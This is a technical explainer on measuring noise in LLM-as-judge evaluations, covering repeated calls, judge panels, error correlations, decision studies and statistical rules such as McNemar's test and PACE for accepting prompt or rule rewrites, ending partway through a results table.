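Elganayni and colleagues' gains on Swiss law exams came from prompts. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues instead rewrote principles adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, aiming to make each principle less ambiguous. One judge model decided whether a chatbot's response complied with the principle under each of 12 instructions, which were modelled on the ways courts read statutes, such as narrowly or broadly.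 The score was the entropy of the 12 verdicts, which is 0 when they all agree and 1 when they split evenly, so a lower score counts as a gain.

| Source | Judge | Gain | Items | Judge calls | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elganayni and colleagues, prompts for four models | DeepSeek-V3 | +2.79 to +5.97 points out of 100 | 2,541 | No repeats mentioned | Standard error of each mean, 0.46 to 0.58 |
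| Elganayni and colleagues, prompts for four models | Qwen3-32B | +4.20 to +6.74 points | 2,541 | No repeats mentioned | Standard error of each mean, 0.35 to 0.50 |
| Elganayni and colleagues, prompt for one model | Lowest score from three judges | +0.79 points | 2,541 | No repeats mentioned | Standard error of each mean, 0.46 to 0.49 |
| He and colleagues, five principles | Qwen2.5-32B | Entropy down by 0.24 to 0.38 | 5,000 | 12 per item, one under each instruction | 95% confidence intervals |

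Neither paper reports how much its judge's scores vary across repeated runs of the same request and prompt. Without that figure, readers can't compare these gains with judge noise alone, but its absence is no reason to dismiss the gains as noise.

We can use the stated uncertainties to check the gains against all the random error together. Elganayni and colleagues calculated their standard errors by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the mean on many random resamples of the results. Each question's score includes its own judge error, so the spread across questions reflects judge noise as well as other random variation. Even if we ignore the reduction in error from using the same questions, the smallest gain under a single judge, 2.79 points, is about four standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

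The gain of 0.79 points under three judges is harder to interpret because its standard error depends on the correlation between the old and new scores, which the paper doesn't give. If the scores were uncorrelated, the standard error would be 0.67 and the gain would be only 1.2 standard errors. The gain would be 1.7 standard errors with a correlation of 0.5, and 2.6 with a correlation of 0.8. A reader therefore can't tell whether this prompt beat the original.

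Decisions inside the loop were less precise than the final test. Scaling the published errors from 2,541 questions to the 240 in the selection set gives each mean a standard error of roughly 1 to 2 points. The loop could detect a 5-point improvement but would often get a half-point change between rounds wrong. Elganayni and colleagues list as a limitation that the loop chose prompts by average score without any measure of uncertainty.

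The falls in entropy are far too large to be sampling error. Entropy here ranges from 0 to 1, so the standard error of a difference over 5,000 items is at most about 0.01, and the smallest fall was 0.24. But part of the original disagreement may have been judge noise, because one call under each instruction can't separate the effect of the instruction from the judge's own randomness. Less disagreement also doesn't make a principle better. One principle originally required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, and the revision only forbids promoting or condoning them. Almost any ordinary chat satisfies the revision, so the readings agree more easily. He et al. discuss this shift. They had seven people check the revisions and kept ones in which most saw no substantial change of meaning.

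Their prompt-based loop also tested up to ten revisions per round on 100 difficult scenarios and stopped when the average entropy improved by less than 0.01. If we assume that the change in entropy had a standard deviation of 0.3 across scenarios, the standard error of the average change would be 0.03, three times the threshold. In that case, the loop may have stopped or continued largely by chance in its last rounds.

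Zhao and colleagues reported both a gain and a repeat test for MADE, which rewrites solutions rather than rules. But they measured the gain on software tasks and ran the repeat test on generated charts, and noise on one kind of task is a weak guide to noise on another.

### Judge noise over 200 items in MÖVE

*MÖVE* shows that the same judge noise can be negligible in one comparison but decide the outcome of another. In ten runs over 200 items per task, at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, GPT-4o Mini's mean scores had 95% confidence intervals 0.009 to 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1.

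The formula roughly reproduces these widths. For one set of outputs scored once, judge noise gives the mean a standard error of $s_w/\sqrt{n}$. The standard deviation of an item's ten scores averaged 0.043 for faithfulness, the steadiest metric, and 0.054 for the least steady. With 200 items, the formula gives intervals 0.012 and 0.015 wide, compared with reported widths of 0.014 and 0.021. The predictions are probably low because the developers averaged the standard deviations, whereas computing $s_w$ means averaging their squares, which gives more weight to occasional large jumps. The near match also suggests that the intervals describe a single run, since averaging over ten runs would make them about a third as wide.

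The 39 models in the benchmark spanned 0.21 to 0.34 points from worst to best, depending on the task. Judge noise of this size is too small to make a weak model score as well as a strong one. But the average gap between neighbours in the ranking was only 0.006 to 0.009 points, smaller than most of the intervals. Each task score includes metrics that don't use a judge, which reduces the effect of the noise somewhat, but *MÖVE* still recommends reading its rankings as broad tiers.

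Its separate analysis of the rankings, based on resampling the items, supports the same conclusion. Only 7 of 38 neighbouring pairs had non-overlapping intervals in summarization, 2 in question answering and 1 in topic extraction. Requiring non-overlapping intervals is a strict criterion, however. If both means have the same standard error, the gap between them must be at least 3.9 times that error, while an ordinary two-sided test requires 2.8 times and a paired test usually less. A paired analysis would probably separate some neighbours that look tied.

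A loop that rewrites rules nearly always compares versions that differ only slightly. Suppose a new rule raises faithfulness by 0.01. With a standard deviation of 0.043 per score, judge noise alone gives the gain a standard error of 0.004 over 200 items and 0.011 over 30. The gain is more than twice the standard error with 200 items but smaller than the standard error with 30. Even with 200 items, the gain may not be distinguishable from the variation in $s_d$.

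The formula also doesn't account for the choice of judge. When GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral-Large-3 scored the same 200 outputs, the standard deviation between the three judges averaged 0.100 for faithfulness, more than twice the 0.043 within one judge. For the least stable metric it was 0.221, about four times the figure within one judge. The judges' rankings of the outputs differed about as much as their scores, so a constant difference in leniency can't explain most of the disagreement. Scoring more items with GPT-4o Mini alone would not have revealed this disagreement.

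## Averaging over repeated calls and over several judges

More calls to GPT-4o Mini would not have revealed it either, because repeated calls only bring a judge's score closer to that judge's own average. A developer who wants a more precise estimate of the gain can pay for more conversations, more calls per reply or more judges, each of which reduces a different part of the error.

### Five calls on 30 conversations or one call on 150

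In the support example, the gain had a standard error of 0.24 with 30 conversations and one call per reply. Making five calls per reply lowers it only to 0.20, and no number of calls could lower it below 0.18, because repeated calls leave $s_d$ unchanged. Using the same 300 judge calls to score new replies would lower the standard error further.

| Design | Assistant replies | Judge calls | Standard error |
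|---|---|---|---|
| 30 conversations, one call per reply | 60 | 60 | 0.24 |
| 30 conversations, five calls per reply | 60 | 300 | 0.20 |
| 30 conversations, five replies under each rule, one call per reply | 300 | 300 | 0.15 |
| 150 conversations, one call per reply | 300 | 300 | 0.11 |

The 0.15 is based on the assumption that chance variation between replies makes up 60% of $s_d^2$. Wang's comparison of two closely related models suggests the share could be higher, in which case generating new replies to the old conversations would work almost as well as using new conversations.

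In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tested this tradeoff between repeated calls and new questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that spent the same budget on new questions first. MMLU needs no judge, so the repeated calls were to the models taking the exam, but the same arithmetic applies to judge calls.

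### When repeated calls are the better purchase

An extra conversation requires two new replies, and if the assistant is an agent that works for ten minutes on each, the replies cost far more than the scores. Let $C$ be the cost of one more conversation, including a reply under each rule, and $c$ the cost of one judge call. For a fixed budget, the variance of the gain is smallest with

$$k = \frac{s_w}{s_d}\sqrt{\frac{C}{c}}$$

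calls per reply. If a reply costs the same as a judge call, $C/c$ is 2 and the formula gives 0.85, so one call is enough. If a reply costs 50 times as much, $C/c$ is 100 and the best number is six.

Repeats also make sense when no more items are available, such as when a company has only 30 conversations about a rare complaint, though identical repeats may still not be the best use of the money. In Messing's MMLU test, asking each question once stopped reducing the error when the questions ran out, while the guided plan continued with new wordings of the prompt and ended with about half the error.

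A developer may also need a reliable verdict on every item, for instance to pick out the worst replies for the next rewrite. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) formalizes this goal as minimizing the largest error across all the answers, which means giving more calls to answers with noisier scores. In the earlier invented repeat test, four replies had score variances of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. With five calls each, the noisiest reply's mean score has a variance of 0.10. Splitting the same 20 calls 1, 4, 9 and 6 lowers the largest variance to 0.056. In practice, the developer has to estimate the score variances while making the calls. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the problem to several judges with different prices.

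### How many votes settle a pairwise verdict

For pairwise verdicts, averaging usually means taking a majority vote over repeated calls. Yagubyan estimated how many verdicts this requires by drawing random subsets of the 50 recorded for each question and checking how often the subset's majority matched the majority of all 50. A single verdict matched 86.6% of the time. It took 3 verdicts to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%.

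The averages conceal a wide gap between questions. On the 14 questions with flip rates below 10%, a single vote was nearly always enough. On the other 15, reaching 90% took 15 votes, and even 50 votes did not reach 95%. (Yagubyan must have drawn the votes with replacement, since otherwise 50 votes would reproduce the reference exactly.)

A simple calculation from the average flip rate would have been far too optimistic. If every verdict had a 13.6% chance of departing from the majority, a three-vote majority would be wrong only when at least two votes departed, which has a probability of

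$$3 \times 0.136^2 \times 0.864 + 0.136^3 \approx 0.05$$

Yagubyan's curve shows an error of about 10%, twice that error. With 11 votes, the calculation predicts 0.2%, but the observed error is 5%. Calculating from the average underestimates the error because the flips are concentrated on close questions, where extra votes reduce the error slowly. The table assumes two possible verdicts.

| Flip rate of the question | Wrong majority, 3 votes | Wrong majority, 11 votes |
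|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 10% | 1% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 46% | 44% | 39% |

Applying the three-vote formula to each question's flip rate and averaging the results gives about 10% for both judges, which matches the curve. Four of GPT-4o-mini's questions had flip rates of 44% or 46%. At 46%, a question needs roughly 420 votes before the majority is 95% certain.

Few decisions justify 420 calls on one question, and comparing two rules doesn't require them. A 54-to-46 split is close to a tie, so picking the wrong winner distorts the overall result only if the developer records it as a full win. Averaging the vote shares avoids this by counting a conversation on which the new rule gets 27 of 50 votes as 0.54, whereas a majority vote would count it the same as a 50-to-0 win. Yagubyan recommends at least ten trials per question even for basic work. That makes sense when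 each verdict is used on its own, but when verdicts are averaged over a selection set, using the same calls on new conversations usually improves precision more.

The reference in this experiment was the judge's own 50-vote majority, which may be wrong. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) points out that the accuracy of a vote depends on which way the calls lean as well as on how much they vary. If a judge picks the better answer in only 40% of calls, adding votes makes its verdicts more consistent but less accurate. A majority of three votes picks the better answer 35% of the time, and a majority of eleven picks it 25% of the time.

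### Votes from one judge share its mistakes

Yang and colleagues measured how much of a judge's error remains after majority voting. They audited eight judges (four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2), sampling each several times at temperature 0.7 and taking the majority vote as the verdict of a "jury". The error correlation, $\rho$, is 0 if errors in votes on the same item are independent and 1 if the votes are always all right or all wrong.

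On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons, the correlation between votes, $\rho$, was 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax judges. Accuracy for the smallest Qwen3 model rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, a total gain of eight comparisons. The high correlation explains why accuracy changed so little. With $\rho$ at 0.95, two votes on the same comparison disagree only about 2.5% of the time, so a majority vote has almost nothing to correct. However, this judge is a poor test of how much a jury can help, because it was right less than half the time and independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 44%.

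Across these juries, predictions that assumed independent errors missed the observed accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on a second set, PandaLM. Yang and colleagues then let the judge's chance of being right vary from item to item, with a spread set by $\rho$, and the median misses fell to 0.8 and 0.4 points. Yagubyan's curve needed the same correction, because the average error rate is of little use for predicting how voting will perform unless one also knows how unevenly the errors are spread across items.

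Switching to a newer or larger judge did not reliably help either. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7%, but on PandaLM the largest Qwen3 model scored slightly below the smallest (76.9% against 77.9%). No step between adjacent MiniMax releases changed accuracy by more than 2.2 points on any of the pairwise datasets. Stronger judges were less sensitive to answer order, but MiniMax M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers were swapped. The audit covers only two model families and a handful of prompts, and outsiders can't isolate the differences between MiniMax releases, so the results can't be used to predict the effect of another upgrade. Developers therefore have a reason to test a new version on saved replies before switching.

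### How much a panel can average out

Some disagreements appear only when a different model judges. Yagubyan's two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, agreed on the majority verdict for 22 of 29 questions, or 76% (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.51). With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 58% to 88%. Each majority came from 50 votes, so random variation explains only part of the disagreement. On one question labelled hard, GPT-4o-mini chose the same answer in all 50 runs, while GPT-4.1-mini chose the other in 45. On three of the seven disputed questions, GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers tied.

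A *judge panel* averages the scores of several judges, and the benefit depends on how similar their errors are. Suppose that each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and that any two judges' errors have a correlation of $r$. The mean of $J$ judges then has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{J}\right)$$

Only the second term shrinks as the panel grows. With $r$ at 0.5, three judges leave 67% of a single judge's variance, nine leave 56%, and no panel, however large, leaves less than 50%. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so three judges reduce it by 18% and an infinite panel would reduce it by 29%.

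The reciprocal of the bracket is the *effective number of judges*, the size of an independent panel with the same variance:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\,r}$$

Three judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5 independent ones.

### Measured correlations between judges

Published estimates of $r$ are high enough that large panels give little benefit for their cost. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, using items that 100 people had labelled. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined 21 configurations of model and prompt to check product labels for online shops. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared small open-weight judges with frontier models on pairs of answers where the better answer was known.

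| Source | Panel | Mean error correlation | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models, 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 model-and-prompt configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 open-weight models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

In Kohli's data, nine judges supplied only 2.18 effective votes, and the first five already accounted for 1.96 of them. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas judges with independent errors would almost always have been right. The panel was right on 72.0% of items in the main dataset, against 71.8% for its best member, and on two other datasets the best member beat it by 6.5 and 2.5 points. *SynthAVE*, by contrast, reports that its 21 configurations together outperformed every individual one. A developer who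 wants to use only the best judge also needs human labels to identify it.

The effective number of judges does not measure how accurate they are. Hossain and colleagues' three frontier judges averaged 92% accuracy and made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. The open-weight judges averaged 63%. On the 400 comparisons that both groups judged, the frontier panel was equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges and the open-weight panel to 3.75, yet their majority votes were right 93.3% and 60.3% of the time, respectively. The frontier panel did better because its judges made few errors, even though those errors were highly correlated. Combining frontier and open-weight judges raised the effective number to 3.8, but accuracy was 91.5%, lower than with the three frontier judges alone. On a second dataset, where the frontier judges were much less accurate, the mixed panel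 did best.

It is less clear how to choose judges whose errors differ. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between configurations of the same model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Hossain and colleagues also found a lower correlation across families on one dataset, but a smaller difference in the opposite direction on another. Prompt style made no difference on the one dataset where they report it. Pairs of frontier judges from different companies had about the same correlation as pairs of Gemini models from Google (0.42 and 0.40). Using judges from different companies therefore does not guarantee less correlated errors, and the developer has to measure the correlation on items with known answers.

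Votes from a panel of judges, like repeated calls, can be mistaken for separate items. Ten judges voting on 100 comparisons produce 1,000 votes but only 100 items. Hossain and colleagues ran a significance test on resampled sets of 100 comparisons, once counting votes and once counting comparisons. On questions that tested whether an answer stayed on topic, the result was significant in 79% of the sets when they counted votes and in 52% when they counted comparisons. For mathematics, the two methods almost always agreed.

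### One model under several prompts

A panel can also consist of one model given several prompts. Scale AI, a company that builds and evaluates AI agents for businesses, reports that its evaluation scores for a student chatbot varied by as much as 10 to 15% from day to day on identical tests. It now averages the scores of three judges whose prompts ask for the same thing in slightly different words, and says that this cut the variance by at least 50%.

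This is Scale's own figure, published without the data or method behind it, but it is plausible for day-to-day noise. Averaging three calls with fully independent errors would cut the variance by 67%, and a 50% cut corresponds to a correlation of 0.25 between the errors. Three calls with the same prompt might have done as well, but Scale doesn't report that comparison. The better argument for different prompts is that they also average over the effects of wording, which repeating the same prompt leaves in place.

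### Errors that cancel between two rules

Most of these correlations describe errors in single labels or in choices between quite different answers. When two rules are compared, a judge's constant leniency cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. A misunderstanding of what the customer wanted also cancels if it lowers both replies' scores by the same number of points. Averaging out such errors with a panel therefore makes the two scores more accurate, but not the measured gain of one rule over the other.

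Judge noise remains, and so does any bias toward a feature that one rule produces, such as replies that open by restating the problem. A panel averages out differences between judges in the size of this bias, but a bias that all the judges share equally stays in the measured gain in full, however many judges or conversations are used.

The limit of 50% in the formula applies to a fixed set of conversations. If all the judges misread the same conversations, but their mistakes favour the old rule in some and the new rule in others, adding conversations still averages the mistakes out. If the judges share a preference for one rule across every conversation, adding judges or conversations does not reduce that error.

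Using a panel of judges doesn't have to increase the number of calls. Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges so that each scores an equal share of the outputs. They tested this on MT-Bench with five calls per question and checked how often each method's top-ranked model differed from the full panel's. It differed in 51% of resamples with a single judge, 27% with five judges all scoring the same answer, and 20% with five judges in rotation, each scoring a different answer. Rotation did better than having all five judges score the same answer because its five calls also covered five answers. The reference was the panel's own average, so the experiment shows how to approximate a panel with fewer calls, but not whether the panel was right. When comparing two rules, the developer should send both replies to a conversation to the same judge so that the judge's leniency still cancels out.

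### Decision studies

Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, offers a way to choose all these numbers together. It treats the items and raters in a test as samples from the many that could have been there. A *generalizability study* estimates how much each source contributes to the variance, using a pilot in which every judge scores every item. A *decision study* then puts those estimates into a formula and predicts the error of designs that nobody has run yet. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, gives the error variance of a comparison between systems as

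$$\frac{V_{\text{items}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{raters}}}{J} + \frac{V_{\text{rest}}}{nJ}$$

for $n$ items and $J$ raters. The first term reflects how unevenly the systems do on different items, the second how differently the raters favour particular systems, and the third everything left over, including judge noise. A rater's general leniency cancels, so it doesn't appear.

The middle term contains no $n$, so more items can't reduce it. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) measured this effect using 350,000 judgments in which nine judges scored 42 or more systems from 0 to 5, three times each. With one judge and 30 items, two systems' scores had to differ by 0.58 to 1.24 points, depending on the benchmark, to be distinguishable at the 95% level. Unlimited items would lower this threshold only to 0.40 to 1.09 points. A true difference exactly at the threshold would be detected only about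 half the time. On AlpacaEval 2, a set of everyday user requests, one judge needed 153 items to match the reliability of two judges on 30.

The choice of judges strongly affected these results. Anand's nine judges included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one. A common standard for reliability is that 80% of the variance in average scores should reflect real differences between systems. When the pool included all nine judges, a single judge could not meet this standard on any of the four benchmarks, however many items it scored, although on one benchmark the shortfall was within the margin of error. When the pool included only the six current models, a single judge could meet the standard on three of the four.

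Pairwise verdicts in both orders nearly removed the middle term, so one judge was enough to rank the systems. But these verdicts had a position bias, with a system winning 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second. A developer with only one good judge could therefore use pairwise verdicts and run each comparison in both orders, which doubles the number of calls.

In Messing's decision study of a 141-item safety benchmark, combining three prompts with three judges cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one judge with one prompt. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times that baseline cost. Much of the 49% reduction would not carry over to a comparison of two rules, because the largest component of the variance (43.8%) came from differences in the judges' average strictness. Those differences affect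 a published safety rate but cancel when the same judges score both rules.

For the gain of a rewrite, the missing quantity is how much the judges differ about the gain itself. Suppose each judge scored an unlimited number of conversations, and let $s_{\text{judge}}$ be the standard deviation of the gains they would report. If $J$ judges each score every reply $k$ times, the variance is approximately

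$$\text{Var}(\hat{\Delta}) = \frac{s_{\text{judge}}^2}{J} + \frac{1}{n}\left(s_d^2 + \frac{2s_w^2}{Jk}\right)$$

With judges in rotation, each reply gets scores from only one of them, so the last term is $2s_w^2/k$.

A pilot for the support example might have three judges score the 60 saved replies twice, for 360 calls. The differences between a judge's two scores for the same reply give $s_w$, and the spread of the three measured gains, after subtracting the part due to noise, gives $s_{\text{judge}}$. With only three judges, the estimate of $s_{\text{judge}}$ would have a relative standard error of around 50% even without other noise. Caching would ruin the pilot. Anand's access service at first returned stored copies for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the judge noise look like zero. A decision study based on those data would show no benefit from a second call.

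### A costed choice

We assume that $s_{\text{judge}}$ is 0.10 points in the support example. Anand's smallest threshold with unlimited items implies a spread of about 0.20 on a shorter scale, but that figure comes from comparing different systems, and judges should disagree less about two versions of one rule. We also assume that a judge call costs 1 cent and that the five judges are equally good, noisy and expensive. The last two columns give the total cost if a reply costs 1 cent, as for a simple chatbot, and if it costs 50 cents, as for an agent that uses tools.

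| Conversations | Judges | Calls per reply | Standard error | Cost, 1-cent replies | Cost, 50-cent replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 | $1.20 | $30.60 |
| 30 | 1 | 5 | 0.22 | $3.60 | $33.00 |
| 30 | 5, all on every reply | 5 | 0.20 | $3.60 | $33.00 |
| 150 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 | $6.00 | $153.00 |
| 150 | 5, in rotation | 1 | 0.12 | $6.00 | $153.00 |
| 150 | 5, all on every reply | 5 | 0.10 | $18.00 | $165.00 |

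The standard errors for a single judge are higher than in the first table because they now include the chance that the gain would have been different with another judge. One call to each of five judges costs the same as five calls to one judge and always gives a smaller error under these assumptions. Rotation improves on a single judge in the same way without adding a call. Both conclusions depend on the judges being about equally good. If one is clearly more accurate on human-rated replies, adding weaker judges can make the result worse, as it did in two of Kohli's three datasets.

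Whether to add conversations or calls depends on the price of a reply. With 1-cent replies, the $18 for the last design would be better spent on 450 conversations with judges in rotation, which would lower the standard error to 0.08. With 50-cent replies, it is better to add judges to the existing 30 conversations first, since this costs $2.40 more and lowers the standard error from 0.26 to 0.20. Reaching 0.20 with one call per reply and judges in rotation would take about 45 conversations and $46.

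The claimed gain of 0.20 is still hard to confirm. Five judges in rotation would need about 385 conversations, costing roughly $15 or $390, to detect a true gain of that size with 80% power. With one judge, the smallest detectable gain can't fall below 0.25 (2.49 times 0.10), so no number of conversations would be enough.

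## Choosing a rule for accepting or rejecting a rewrite

Few loops can run 385 conversations for each candidate, so most have to accept or reject rewrites based on a noisy measurement of the gain. No acceptance rule can remove that noise. A stricter rule keeps fewer rewrites that don't help but also discards more that do, and a looser rule has the opposite effect.

### How often greedy acceptance is wrong

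Suppose a candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent and the two scores have independent errors of the same size. The candidate is then as likely to score higher as lower, so greedy acceptance keeps it half the time.

Many loops write several candidates per round and compare the highest-scoring one with the incumbent. If four candidates are all exactly as good as the incumbent, the five scores differ only by chance, and each has a one-in-five chance of being the highest. The loop therefore has an 80% chance of replacing the incumbent with a candidate that is no better. With $K$ candidates, the chance is $K/(K+1)$. If the loop rescored the incumbent for each candidate, the four comparisons would be independent, each with a 50% chance of favoring the candidate, and the chance of replacement would be $1 - (1/2)^4$, or 94%. Tied scores lower all these chances of replacement, because greedy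 acceptance requires a strictly higher score.

The calculation implies that half of the error variance in a candidate's gain comes from the candidate's own score and half from the incumbent's score, which all four gains share. In Hu and Tang's runs, the candidate's score contributed 44 to 60% of the variance, so an equal split is a reasonable assumption.

Greedy acceptance also keeps many harmful rewrites. In the support example, with 30 conversations and a standard error of 0.24, it would keep a candidate that is truly 0.10 points worse about a third of the time. But it would keep one that is truly 0.20 points better 80% of the time, compared with 21% for a one-sided 5% test.

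### Stricter rules and their costs

| Rule | Keeps the candidate when | What it controls | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | The measured gain is above zero | Nothing | Many false acceptances |
| Fixed margin | The gain exceeds a set number of points | False acceptances, if the margin fits the noise | Small real gains |
| Paired test | Wins outnumber losses by more than chance explains | False acceptances of one candidate on fresh items | Most small gains on small sets |
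| Threshold from prior knowledge | The expected true gain is above zero | The average value of a decision | A pilot with many items |
| Select, then confirm | The best candidate on one half also wins on the other half | The advantage of picking the luckiest score | Half the items at each step |
| Sequential test | The evidence reaches a preset level at any point | False acceptances, even with early stopping | Some power compared with a fixed test |

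A fixed margin is the simplest change, but its error rate depends on the selection set. In the support example, with a margin of 0.20 points, an equally good candidate would pass 20% of the time with 30 conversations, 6% with 100 and under 1% with 266. Setting the margin in standard errors is safer. The one-sided 5% test uses a margin of 1.645 standard errors, which is 0.39 points with 30 conversations and 0.13 with 266.

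That 5% applies to one candidate. If the loop takes the best of four equal candidates, the rate rises to about 14%, under the same assumptions that gave 80% for greedy acceptance. Testing each candidate at 1.25%, a quarter of the original level, keeps the overall rate below 5% but raises the required margin to 0.54 points with 30 conversations.

For right-or-wrong outcomes, the usual paired test is *McNemar's test*. It ignores the items on which both versions are right or both are wrong. Among the remaining $m$ items, a win is one that only the candidate gets right and a loss is one that only the incumbent gets right. If the candidate is no better, each of these items is at best a fair coin toss, so the probability of $w$ or more wins is at most

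$$p = \frac{1}{2^m}\sum_{j=w}^{m}\binom{m}{j}$$

Five wins and no losses give a $p$ of 0.03, which passes at the 5% level. Twenty wins and 15 losses give the same net gain of five items, but $p$ is about 0.25. A rewrite cannot pass the test if its wins and losses total fewer than five.

*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adapts this test for agents that edit their own written instructions. It lets the developer give a loss more weight than a win. If a loss counts double, the candidate has to win significantly more than two thirds of the differing items, so five straight wins are no longer enough ($p$ = 0.13), but eight are ($p$ = 0.04). SAGE also rejects any edit that breaks more than a set share of the items the agent already solves. It ended with a higher score than greedy acceptance in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. One score rose from 34.15 to 48.78. However, SAGE has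 three settings that Wang and colleagues tuned on separate data, while greedy acceptance has none. The stricter rules that Hu and Tang tested also did not beat greedy acceptance over whole runs.

### Using what is known about earlier rewrites

A 5% test takes no account of how often rewrites help. Hu and Tang derive a threshold that does. Let $\mu$ be the average true effect of a proposed rewrite, $s$ the standard deviation of those effects, and $e$ the standard error of the measured gain. If the effects and errors are normal and the errors are independent, the best threshold for a single decision is

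$$\tau^* = -\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}$$

Greedy acceptance, which uses a threshold of zero, is therefore right only if the average rewrite neither helps nor hurts. When most rewrites do harm, the threshold should be higher, and higher still if the measurement is noisy or the candidates hardly differ.

If we assume that rewrites in the support example lower the score by 0.10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.20, the threshold for 30 conversations is 0.14 points. The measured gain of 0.20 passes, but under the formula the expected true gain is only 0.02, and the rest is luck. If the average rewrite lowered the score by 0.20, the threshold would be 0.29 and the new rule would fail.

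Hu and Tang estimated $\mu$ and $s$ from pilot runs in which they scored every candidate on 600 further items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. On TREC, a question-classification task, 75 to 100% of first-round candidates improved on the original. Across their models and tasks, only 4 to 39% of candidates in later rounds improved on the incumbent. One threshold for the whole run would therefore be too strict at the start or too lenient later. The pilot also has to use the same task. Estimates from a different task still prevented the losses that greedy acceptance caused on small selection sets, but they did no better than McNemar's test at 5%.

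The developer can select a candidate on one half of the items and confirm it on the other, which needs no pilot. If four candidates are all equal to the incumbent, one of them will still score highest on the first half 80% of the time. That candidate then has an even chance of beating the incumbent on the second half, so the loop falsely accepts a rewrite 40% of the time. This is half the greedy rate but far above 5%. The developer can lower it by requiring a significant result on the second half, but with 15 conversations few real gains would pass.

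Hu and Tang compared the rules on isolated decisions, drawing a fresh selection set for each. The table gives the average change in accuracy on items outside that set, in percentage points per decision.

| Rule | 16 items | 128 items |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | −0.47 | +0.50 |
| McNemar's test at 5% | +0.06 | +0.49 |
| PACE (a sequential test) | +0.02 | +0.43 |
| Select, then confirm | +0.06 | +0.55 |
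| Margin tuned on a pilot | +0.15 | +0.60 |
| Threshold from prior knowledge | +0.28 | +0.66 |
| Always choosing correctly | +1.40 | +1.61 |

With 16 items, greedy acceptance was the only rule that did harm on average. With 128 items, it did about as well as the 5% tests. The prior-based rule helped mainly by accepting fewer candidates. With 16 items, it accepted a candidate in 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for greedy acceptance, and more than half of the candidates each rule accepted were harmful. Small differences between rows mean little because the averages come from only one or two runs per setting and the two pilot-based rules cover six settings instead of seven.

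### PACE: a bet on every difference

A developer who checks McNemar's test after every item and stops at the first significant result will exceed the 5% error rate, because each check is another chance of a false positive. ZayxShawn's PACE avoids this by treating the comparison as a series of bets. It needs no training and works as follows.

1. The test starts with a wealth of 1.
2. Both versions answer the same item. If both are right or both are wrong, the test skips the item.
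3. If only one version is right, the test bets a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of its wealth on the candidate. A win multiplies the wealth by $1+\lambda$, and a loss multiplies it by $1-\lambda$.
4. The loop accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of a false acceptance. If the items run out first, it keeps the incumbent.

ZayxShawn sets $\lambda$ to 0.5 and $\alpha$ to 0.05, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, a loss halves it, and the target is 20. Reaching the target takes eight straight wins, which bring the wealth to 25.6, since seven bring it only to 17.1. If there is one loss, ten wins are needed.

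The 5% limit holds because the bets don't favour a candidate that is no better. Each bet is then fair or unfavourable, so the average wealth over many repetitions can't exceed 1. Suppose betting stops when the wealth reaches 20. If that happened in more than one repetition in 20, those repetitions alone would push the average above 1. The limit therefore holds however often the developer looks at the result.

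With the bet fixed at $\lambda = 0.5$, the wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the differing items. A candidate that wins 60% is a real improvement, but its wealth tends to shrink, so testing more items does not make acceptance more likely in the long run.

### PACE with and without a real improvement

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that solved school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, with exact-match grading. A separate model proposed one edit to the prompt per round. The selection set had 40 problems, and each accepted edit was checked on another 120. An acceptance counted as false if accuracy on those 120 did not rise, and as harmful if it fell.

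In the first experiment, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so removing it was a large and known improvement. The results are averages over five random seeds.

| Model | Rule | Edits accepted per run | False | Harmful | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 33% | +57 points |
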